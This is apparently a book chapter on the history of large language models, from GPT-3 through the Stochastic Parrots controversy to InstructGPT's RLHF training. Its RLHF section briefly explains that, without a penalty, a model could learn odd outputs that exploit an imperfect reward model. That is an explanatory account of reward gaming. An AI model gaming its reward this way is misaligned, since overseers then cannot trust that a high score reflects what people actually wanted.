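For each token, training uses about six operations per parameter. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10²³ operations. A computer performing a million billion operations per second would take about ten years to do this, compared with weeks or months for the full GPT-2.

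GPT-3 was so expensive to train that Brown and colleagues could not afford to retrain it after a bug left parts of some test sets in the training text. They instead removed the affected questions and scored the model on the rest, which changed most results very little. One participant in the discussions summarized in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared such projects to particle accelerator experiments, because both need separate teams to run the machinery and to look for problems.

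The larger model did much better on tests that GPT-2 had also taken:

| Task | GPT-2 | GPT-3 without examples | GPT-3 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the last word of a passage | 63% | 76% | 86% |
| Answer questions about a passage | 55 points | 81.5 points | 85 points |
| Answer factual questions from memory | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |

GPT-3 came close to the human score of 89 points on questions about a passage. But size did not help equally on all tasks. Even with examples, GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

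### Describing a task by example

The examples in the last column of the table were part of the prompt. In what Brown and colleagues called few-shot prompting, the user shows the model some completed examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, and then an unfinished one. They called it one-shot when there was only one completed example. Unlike fine-tuning, few-shot prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the user has to send the examples again with every request.

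The following prompt is a short adaptation of one in the paper, for correcting grammar:

```
Poor English: She have two brother.
Good English: She has two brothers.
Poor English: The patient was died.
Good English:
```

The completed pair makes a corrected copy of the line above much more likely to follow the last colon than, for instance, a story about a hospital. In the paper's version, GPT-3 wrote "The patient died." The model may then invent another line of poor English, so the developer's program has to cut the text off. The method also doesn't check that a correction keeps the original meaning. When GPT-3 corrected a clumsy sentence about renting a house cheaply, it dropped the word "cheap".

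Brown and colleagues could not say how much GPT-3 learns from the examples in its prompt and how much it recognizes a task from its training text. Word puzzles gave some evidence of learning, because they are unlikely to be common on the web and GPT-3 could rarely solve them without examples. Given 100 examples, it could remove stray symbols from inside a word about two times in three. But it must have learned to translate during pretraining, since no short prompt contains enough French to learn the language from.

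Few-shot prompting made a general model much easier to adapt. Small companies and spammers alike no longer needed a labelled dataset or anyone who knew how to train a model.

### Could people recognize its news articles?

Brown and colleagues tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. They took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the website Newser. Each model received three other news articles as examples, followed by one of the titles, and generated five versions of the article. A program chose the version closest in length to the original, at around 200 words, so nobody could pick out the most convincing one.

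For each model, about 80 Americans read 25 articles, roughly half of them real, and rated how likely it was that a person or a machine had written each one. They could answer "I don't know" but were not allowed to look anything up. To check whether participants were paying attention, another group rated articles from a deliberately bad model. The table gives the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" responses, so guessing would score 50%.

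| Model that wrote the articles | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model, 160 million parameters | 86% |
| 125 million | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% |

Readers identified GPT-3's articles correctly 52% of the time, little better than chance, although they spent more time on articles from larger models. A smaller experiment with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%, compared with 88% for the bad model. But readers already struggled with smaller models, and were right only 62% of the time about articles from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was about the size of GPT-2. A further hundredfold increase in size lowered their accuracy by ten percentage points.

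The article that fooled the most people was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% judged it correctly. The subtitle said that opponents of gay marriage would leave the church. Most readers evidently missed that GPT-3's article contradicts this and itself. In it, the opponents win the vote and the losing side announces a new denomination, even though the first sentence says this denomination will be conservative.

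Kreps and McCain did not ask readers about machine authorship in their GPT-2 survey. In the GPT-3 experiment, participants knew that machines had written some of the articles and still could not identify them. But they were not allowed to look anything up, which took away their best clue. GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the title and subtitle, so it had to make up the details, and an ordinary reader could have checked those with a search engine.

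### Who would misuse it?

Brown and colleagues called the news result a "concerning milestone". They added three misuses to those OpenAI had listed for GPT-2: fraudulent student essays, abuse of legal and government procedures, and the cover stories con artists use to obtain information. They did not expect an immediate wave of misuse. OpenAI had continued to monitor forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud, and since the spring of 2019 it had found few experiments with language models and no successful use. Professional threat analysts also told OpenAI that they saw no change in how state-backed groups operated.

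Brown and colleagues gave unreliability as one explanation for malicious users' limited interest in language models. If a propaganda bot writes nonsense 1% of the time, a person still has to read every post before it goes out. They expected malicious users to become more interested once models were more consistent and easier to steer.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, who had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts, thought GPT-3 had already made such text much easier to produce. Fine-tuning GPT-2 had taken 10 to 12 hours, and the output kept to the style of the manifestos used in training. With GPT-3, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, needed only a short prompt. When they asked about a conspiracy theory without giving examples, the answers were neutral and mostly accurate. After three examples written from a believer's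 point of view, GPT-3 answered the same questions as a believer would. It could also imitate extremist forum discussions with several participants, and it sometimes continued an English prompt in Russian. They took their published samples from the first or second attempt.

The study shows that the texts were easy to produce, but not that they would recruit anyone. McGuffie and Newhouse did not show the texts to readers and recommended a survey as a next step. They noted that researchers still disagree about how much online material contributes to violence. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about a copy of GPT-3 without safeguards.

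### Bias that nobody asked for

A user does not need bad intentions for GPT-3 to write something harmful. Brown and colleagues gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words. For 83% of the occupations, a male word was more likely. They also calculated an average:

bias = average over occupations of log( P(female word) / P(male word) )

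A score of zero would mean no overall preference. GPT-3 scored −1.11. If the logarithm is natural, male words were typically about three times as probable as female ones. When the prompt began with "The competent", the score fell to −2.14, which would make male words more than eight times as probable. With "incompetent", the score was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

They also found that words such as "terrorism" appeared more often in text about Islam than in text about other religions. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) measured this association in detail in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3 complete "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times and counted a completion as violent if it contained a word from a list. They counted 66 violent completions, compared with about 15 when they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians". The weapons and settings varied,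 so GPT-3 was not just repeating a few headlines. When they asked it to complete an analogy, it gave "terrorist" or a related word for "Muslim" 23% of the time. The next most common stereotype they highlighted, "money" for "Jewish", appeared 5% of the time.

The word list was crude. It included "shot", which matches a story in which two men order shots of vodka, and "ax", which matches "relax" if the program counts parts of words. False matches probably inflated the figure of 66, but they can hardly explain the difference between religions, because Abid and colleagues used the same list for all of them.

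Abid and colleagues then tried putting a compliment before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working." Violent completions fell from 66% to an average of 46% across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% with the six most effective. "Calm" made no significant difference. The most effective adjectives changed the subject; "luxurious," for example, led to stories about money and expensive restaurants. The remedy is awkward because a developer would have to add an irrelevant remark to every prompt and accept its effect on the text.

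Later training reduced the problem but did not remove it. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the experiment with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings. They used a longer word list to flag violent completions, then checked the flagged ones by hand. InstructGPT wrote few violent completions about "Muslims", but the rate rose several-fold when they replaced the word with common Muslim names. The training seems to have worked mainly on the words that people had complained about. When the prompt named the religion, ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT. Its bias was still weaker than the one Abid and colleagues had found in GPT-3, partly because the new study counted violence more strictly.

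### Renting out the model

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. A customer's program sent a prompt over the internet, and GPT-3 returned a completion. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the weights. First, sales would help pay for its research. Second, few organizations could run such a large model themselves. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, about eleven times the memory of each processor OpenAI used to train it. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse of the API, whereas it could not recall a published model.

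Developers had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3, and OpenAI limited how much text they could generate and how fast. OpenAI reviewed each product before launch, asking who would use it, how it could go wrong and how open-ended it was. A program that accepts any prompt gives its users nearly everything GPT-3 can do, so it can do more harm than one that only summarizes medical articles. OpenAI therefore preferred products that limited the range of topics, kept outputs short or had a person check the text. It also provided filters for hate speech and sexual content, and it could cut off a customer for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing.

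Under these measures, OpenAI decided what counted as misuse, and their effectiveness was limited by how much OpenAI knew about what its customers' users were doing.

### The objections

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI was now selling a kind of technology it had once withheld for fear of misuse. TechTalks saw signs that the laboratory was turning into a product company. OpenAI itself listed the commercial motive first among its three reasons for offering an API. But an API helps a company both prevent misuse and charge for every request, so OpenAI's choice is weak evidence of which aim mattered more. Its response when AI Dungeon, a popular customer, wanted fewer restrictions is better evidence.

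In September 2020, Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI left the word "exclusive" out of its announcement and stressed that API customers would keep their access. Both statements were accurate, because the exclusivity applied to the model itself. Only Microsoft would be able to use and adapt the underlying code, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that the deal "does seem like the opposite of open". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that it would help Microsoft "democratize" AI through Azure, its cloud computing service.

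Outside researchers depended on OpenAI too. Its academic access program had made the Middlebury study possible, but in September 2020 the program had tens of thousands of applicants and was admitting very few. Those admitted could see only the model's outputs. Researchers had found similar stereotypes in the internal vectors of earlier models, but Abid and colleagues could not examine GPT-3's vectors, so they had to ask it for analogies instead. OpenAI also kept upgrading the models behind the API, so a team repeating a study could not be sure it was testing the same model.

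Some researchers responded by building models that anyone could examine. Connor Leahy, who had given up a plan to publish a copy of GPT-2, co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released GPT-J in June 2021. It had 6 billion parameters, about one thirtieth as many as GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT, a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters, and offered the largest to researchers on request. Two months later, BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that anyone could download.

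Outsiders had taken about six months to publish a model similar to the full GPT-2. An open model the size of GPT-3 took more than two years to become available to everyone, largely because of the cost of training one. BLOOM's license prohibits various harmful uses, but BigScience cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Open models were the uncontrolled models that McGuffie and Newhouse had feared, but researchers could also study them without a company's permission.

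### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon was among the first products to bring GPT-3 to a large audience. In this text adventure game from Latitude, a Utah startup, the player types what a character does or says and the model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game with GPT-2 in December 2019, attracted 100,000 players that month, and added GPT-3 in July 2020.

People soon used AI Dungeon to try out GPT-3 without waiting for an API account. Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton (nickwalton00) wrote on Twitter in August 2020 that the company had tried to prevent this by having GPT-2 produce the first reply to a player's custom opening, with GPT-3 taking over afterwards. Many players took their stories in a sexual direction. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) describes players who valued the game for its erotic writing and others who complained that it brought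 up sex unprompted. OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what its models could do, and did not require Latitude to use the content filters that most customers had to use.

In April 2021 OpenAI demanded that Latitude act against stories involving the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system had revealed the stories, but Latitude later wrote in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it had learned players were publishing them and had approached OpenAI itself. OpenAI then changed its content policy and gave Latitude a choice between quickly building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked fantasy violence and sex between adults. Latitude believed that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

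Latitude built its own filter in a hurry and switched it on at the end of April without telling players. The phrase "8-year-old laptop" reportedly triggered it. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said the filter had blocked a scene in which a mother hugged her children before work, and had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle after a swear word appeared. Other players posted screenshots of stories it should have caught but did not.

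Many players were angrier about their privacy. Latitude's employees would now read flagged stories, including unpublished ones, and if a flag seemed justified they might look through the player's other stories. Some players had used the game to write about painful experiences, and one who had been abused as a child compared the new policy to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom. Players also learned that a security researcher had been able to access their stories between April 15 and 19. The researcher analyzed 188,000 of them and found sexually explicit words in 31%. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude said it had fixed the flaw promptly but admitted it had taken too long to tell the public.

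Latitude banned some players by mistake and others over text they had not written. Players found unsuitable material in the stories Latitude had used for fine-tuning. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from such material. When a filter checks a whole story, it is hard to determine whether the player or the model introduced the offending part.

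In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading private stories and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes the agreement. When a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of refusing it. Latitude later changed its main supplier.

OpenAI's control over the API clearly had an effect, since Latitude acted within days of OpenAI's demand. But this came nine months after GPT-3 had reached the game, even though players had reported sexual scenes involving children since the first months of AI Dungeon. OpenAI had also exempted Latitude from its usual filters, which suggests that a showcase product could get easier terms. The August agreement then moved much of the disputed writing to models that OpenAI did not control.

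### What OpenAI reported in 2022

After almost two years of running the API, OpenAI described the misuse it had found in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Miles Brundage wrote with seven colleagues. The post says that misuse had often taken "different forms than we feared most". OpenAI had mainly prepared for influence operations, or covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, and their purposes went far beyond disinformation. They included spam advertising dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, neither of which had figured prominently in OpenAI's predictions.

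OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. In a trial that allowed longer texts, it found that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. It now thought that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be more dangerous. During the debate over GPT-2, Eric Zelikman had made a similar point about short comments.

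OpenAI also admitted to mistakes. It had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and filtered toxic material from its training text less strictly than it might have for a product. It had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no policy on them. Academic tests often failed to measure the problems it saw in practice. Some, for instance, covered only gender bias in occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions where real users asked for free text.

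None of this shows that the predicted misuses were rare. The post contains no counts by type, and OpenAI said only that it was looking into ways to share statistics. OpenAI first designed its detection systems to find political disinformation, so it is significant that so many of the cases were of other kinds. But a spammer who sends thousands of similar requests is much easier to spot than an intelligence service that generates a few posts a day through an ordinary-looking account. Outsiders could not check how common each kind of misuse was, because only OpenAI had the records.

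OpenAI had removed the waiting list by the time it published the post, so anyone in a supported country could sign up. It said it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

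## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the dismissals at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, recalled in an oral history published by Quanta Magazine (2025) that after GPT-3 appeared, Gebru's colleagues kept pushing to build something bigger. Gebru asked Bender whether anyone had written about the downsides of ever larger language models, and the two wrote a paper on the subject with five others. By the time Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* at a conference in March 2021, Gebru and Mitchell no longer worked at Google.

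### Energy and training data

Bender and colleagues reviewed existing research rather than running experiments, and they began with energy. They cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and others that one machine-translation experiment had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Answering users' requests, they added, might eventually use more energy than training. Their main concern was that climate change would harm people who were unlikely to benefit from the models. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, and floods had recently affected more than 800,000 people in Sudan, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

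"Stochastic Parrots" also examined the text used to train language models. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit, and had used those pages to build the filter that selected much of GPT-3's training text. Of Reddit's American users, 67% were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The makers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad words". Most of the words concerned sex, so this also removed pages on which gay people wrote about themselves.

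Bender and colleagues concluded that racist and misogynistic views were more common in such data than in the population. Their evidence was indirect, because the age and sex of Reddit's users do not establish what the linked pages contain. They had a stronger argument when they pointed out that nobody had measured what the filters removed. They called this problem "documentation debt", in which a dataset is both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They proposed that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as the budget covers.

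### Why a parrot?

Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability), a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. They argued that a model has no intention to convey anything and no picture of its reader, because its training data consists only of text. When people talk, they have something to convey and keep track of what the listener already knows. Readers assume the same of a stranger's writing and form a picture of the person behind it. They read a model's output the same way, and so find a meaning that nobody put there.

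The argument came from an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. But it has never seen anything on land, so it cannot help when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.

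The first of two kinds of consequence concerns research. If a model can pass tests of language understanding without understanding anything, high scores bring the field no closer to its goal, and the effort spent on them is wasted. This conclusion depends entirely on the claim about understanding.

The other consequences concern harm, and most of them hold whether or not models understand language. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them". A program that understood Arabic might make such mistakes less often, but its fluent errors would still mislead readers, and no author would be accountable for them. Energy use, undocumented data and learned stereotypes do not depend on understanding. Neither does the risk that a model will reveal personal information from its training text, which researchers had found to be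 greater in larger models. Deliberate misuse would probably become more dangerous if models understood more.

### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

In November 2020, Google's managers told Gebru to retract the paper or at least remove the names of Google's employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced an email in which Gebru described the episode to an internal group for women and their allies. She wrote that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it. After two months without comments from them, she wrote, she was called to a meeting at a few hours' notice and given about a week to retract. A manager could only read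 her the objections from a confidential document, and she was not allowed to know who had written them.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave a different account in an email to staff. He wrote that the team had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for an answer. The reviewers then found that it ignored research on more efficient models and ways to reduce bias. Gebru had demanded to know whom the managers had consulted and exactly what each person consulted had said, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused. Dean said that Google had accepted her resignation.

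Gebru said she had been fired. She had offered to leave at a later date under certain conditions, but Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, wrote to her that her employment should end sooner because parts of her email to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager" (quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*). "Fired" is the better description because Google chose the date and gave a further reason for ending her employment.

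The published paper discusses efficient computing and smaller models, but it cannot show whether Dean's criticism of the draft was fair. It cites web pages that its authors opened in January 2021, so they had revised it since Google's review. Even if the criticism was fair, authors normally just add missing references. Removing employees' names would not have corrected the omissions, which suggests that Google was worried about its association with the paper as well as the paper's quality.

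Google suspended Mitchell's access to its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her on February 19. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Outsiders could not check this accusation. Mitchell had publicly criticized Google's treatment of Gebru. On the day of her dismissal, she wrote that the team was "increasingly being punished" for the trauma Gebru's firing had caused, according to Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021).

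Mitchell appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to the acknowledgments, an employer had required some authors to remove their names. Bender listed all seven authors in slides for a September 2021 talk. The three missing from the published paper were Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

### Could a company criticize its own products?

Within two days of Gebru's announcement, more than 1,400 people, including nearly 600 Google employees, had signed a letter of support, as Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. Samy Bengio, a senior scientist at Google, resigned after the dismissals and went to Apple. Google put another executive, Marian Croak, in charge of its responsible AI research and told employees it would change its research and diversity policies, according to Engadget's *Google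 has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021).

Two researchers lost their jobs, and the dispute also damaged trust in Google's ethics research. "Stochastic Parrots" revealed no secrets and consisted mostly of other people's published findings, yet Google had tried to keep its name off the paper. Readers of Google's later ethics research could not know which papers the company had stopped, or which ones its employees had decided not to write. Researchers inside a company had better access to its models than outsiders did, but they needed its permission to publish.

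### The energy figures and the case for scale

Google's engineers responded to the energy argument in April 2021. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, examined the experiment behind the figure of 284 tonnes, in which a program tried out many network designs. Strubell's team had assumed less efficient equipment and full-size models, but Google had used efficient chips and small test models. Patterson and colleagues put the true emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

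This was a serious correction to the best-known figure, but the concern about energy still holds. The same study estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the disputed number. Efficiency has improved since, but use has grown faster. The International Energy Agency expects data centers to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, November 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*).

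Other critics defended larger models because they worked. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he had given GPT-3 logic questions to expose it as a party trick, then had to admit to his group that it was much more. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania found that work that took a doctoral student five years could perhaps be repeated in a month. Sam Bowman and other researchers who had checked benchmark results for years repeatedly saw old, simple ideas succeed once someone scaled them up.

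### Do the models represent meaning?

Part of this dispute is about what meaning is. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system with only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Each word leads only to more words, so at some point the symbols must connect to the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that a word's meaning lies largely in its role among other concepts, a position that *Stop saying LLM* (2025) contrasts with Bender's. For example, "checkmate" gets most of its meaning from its relation to kings, threats and legal moves. On this view, a model could learn a good deal of meaning from text alone.

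Experiments can test a narrower claim, that language models have no internal model of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they reported reading the state of the board from the model's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. The model had clearly learned more than which moves tend to follow one another, though a game is far simpler than the world.

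*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tasks modeled on invented languages, in which following an instruction meant going against familiar word patterns. Models shifted towards the instructed meaning in all three families of rules, though some models failed to follow some rules. The paper does not claim that the models understand as people do.

By 2026 there was stronger evidence from mathematics. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was put into Lean the next day (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so it cannot find sense in an empty proof the way a generous reader may in a fluent but empty paragraph. Chance cannot explain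 a long proof of an open problem, though Bender told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one to consulting a Magic 8 ball (The Student Life, *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*).

The word "haphazardly" therefore no longer fits. But a valid proof is not evidence that a model intends to communicate anything, and mathematics depends less on contact with the physical world than most uses of language do. Today's systems also differ from those Bender and colleagues described, because developers now train models on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers as well as on text prediction. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) defends a narrower version of the parrot metaphor, in which a system writes fluently "with no informed intention" and without accountability. Salvaggio hesitates over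 the claim that the text reflects no model of the reader, because companies spend so much effort tuning their systems to please readers.

### Which warnings held up

The warning about undocumented data held up best. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size or how it had assembled the training data. Later tests of GPT-3's successors showed that stereotypes also persisted. Fluent errors became a familiar problem in commercial products, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that GPT-4 could confidently state things that were entirely made up.

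Even when a model's proofs are reliable, the text has no accountable author, and a person still has to take responsibility for the result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) objected in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mathematicians accept a theorem after reading, criticizing and reusing it, and that they have too little time to do this for so many papers. The mathematician Najib Idrissi, who regularly uses models to prove things, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that he asks two or three others to find faults in a promising argument and then reads it critically himself.

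Some of the paper's other warnings look weaker. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could retrain models often enough to keep up with changing social views, but companies now release new models several times a year. Their warning that generated text would help extremists recruit was based on McGuffie and Newhouse's study of GPT-3, which had not tested how the text affected readers. Their claim that larger models were leading researchers into a dead end looks weakest.

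### Present harms and future systems

In 2021, researchers worried about present harms and those worried about future, more capable systems had not yet split into separate camps. Bender and colleagues thanked Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who had both worked on the release of GPT-2, for their comments. But many language researchers took sides for or against the paper, and a doctoral student at the time told Quanta Magazine that one more or less had to.

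Gebru and Bender came to see talk of superintelligence as part of the harm. *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, an interview introduced by Duran (2026), discusses whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme that helps companies seize resources and concentrate power. Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "AI" lumps together unrelated technologies, such as chess programs, protein prediction and chatbots, making them look like one thing that can do everything. On this view, attention to a hypothetical catastrophe flatters the companies and distracts regulators from the people whom the companies' products already harm.

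Bowman made the opposite case in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He argued that researchers who fight hype by citing the failures of outdated models leave the public unprepared for what newer ones can do. Those who worry about future systems add that society can correct a biased product after it has done damage, but may get no chance to correct a system it cannot control. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) raises the related concern that people may see little need to regulate something they picture as a parrot.

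The capabilities of language models in 2026 support Bowman's point about underestimating them, but do not establish that a catastrophe is coming or justify neglecting the people affected now. Some measures also address both sets of concerns, since a developer that documents its data and tests a model before release is better able to find both stereotypes and dangerous abilities.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister company, tried to list established and anticipated harms together. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes 21 risks in six groups, including discrimination, energy use, fraud, cyberattacks and misplaced trust in chatbots. The list covers most of what Bender and colleagues had warned about and much of what OpenAI had feared from GPT-2. It has no category for AI escaping human control, the risk the two sides argued about most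 openly when the open letters of 2023 appeared.

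## InstructGPT and training models to follow instructions

Bender, Weidinger and their colleagues had warned about toxic text, stereotypes and misinformation. In January 2022 OpenAI's alignment team cited both groups and traced such problems to the way GPT-3 learned. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token of a web page. The team's remedy was InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained further on human ratings.

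### A request that GPT-3 continued

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares how GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences. Instead of answering, GPT-3 wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing how the text would continue if it came from a random web page. The guess was reasonable, because a web page with one such line may well be a list of exercises. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see them.

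GPT-3 could often do what a user wanted, but not reliably. When researchers asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it once wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one, but on other attempts it answered about half the time. Few-shot prompting helped, but only for users who knew how to do it.

### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they trained InstructGPT in three steps using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

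To train InstructGPT, OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, called demonstrations, to some 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. The contractors wrote others themselves, because people rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers, producing a model that imitated the contractors.

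The next step replaces writing with judging. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the models. Nine answers contain 36 pairs, so one ranking yields many comparisons. The researchers used them to train a reward model, a language model with 6 billion parameters that returns a single score instead of text. Training minimizes this loss, averaged over all prompts:

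loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer the contractor preferred, y₂ the other answer, and r the score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that a contractor would prefer y₁.

Suppose a contractor prefers the explanation of the moon landing to GPT-3's list of requests, and the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of that preference is σ(1), or 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training would then raise the explanation's score and lower the list's. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the researchers shifted all scores by the same amount to make the contractors' own demonstrations average zero.

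In the last step, the model writes answers to about 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. No person reads these answers. Training maximizes the following:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

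The first average is over prompts and the model's answers to them. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the earlier model, which imitates the contractors. The β term penalizes the model in training for drifting away from the earlier one. Without this penalty, it could learn to write odd texts that score highly only because the reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly.

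Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If training has doubled the probability of each token in a 100-token answer, the logarithm of the ratio is 100 × 0.69, or 69, and the penalty is 0.02 × 69, or about 1.4. The penalty reduces a score of 1.5 to about 0.1.

The γ term rewards the model for still predicting passages z from GPT-3's original training text. The researchers added it because RLHF alone made the model worse at some standard tests, a decline they called an "alignment tax". The reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3 (60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640). OpenAI therefore said the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

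### Whose preferences?

The contractors came from the hiring site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI selected them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers about sensitive text and rankings. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and usually only one contractor judged each comparison.

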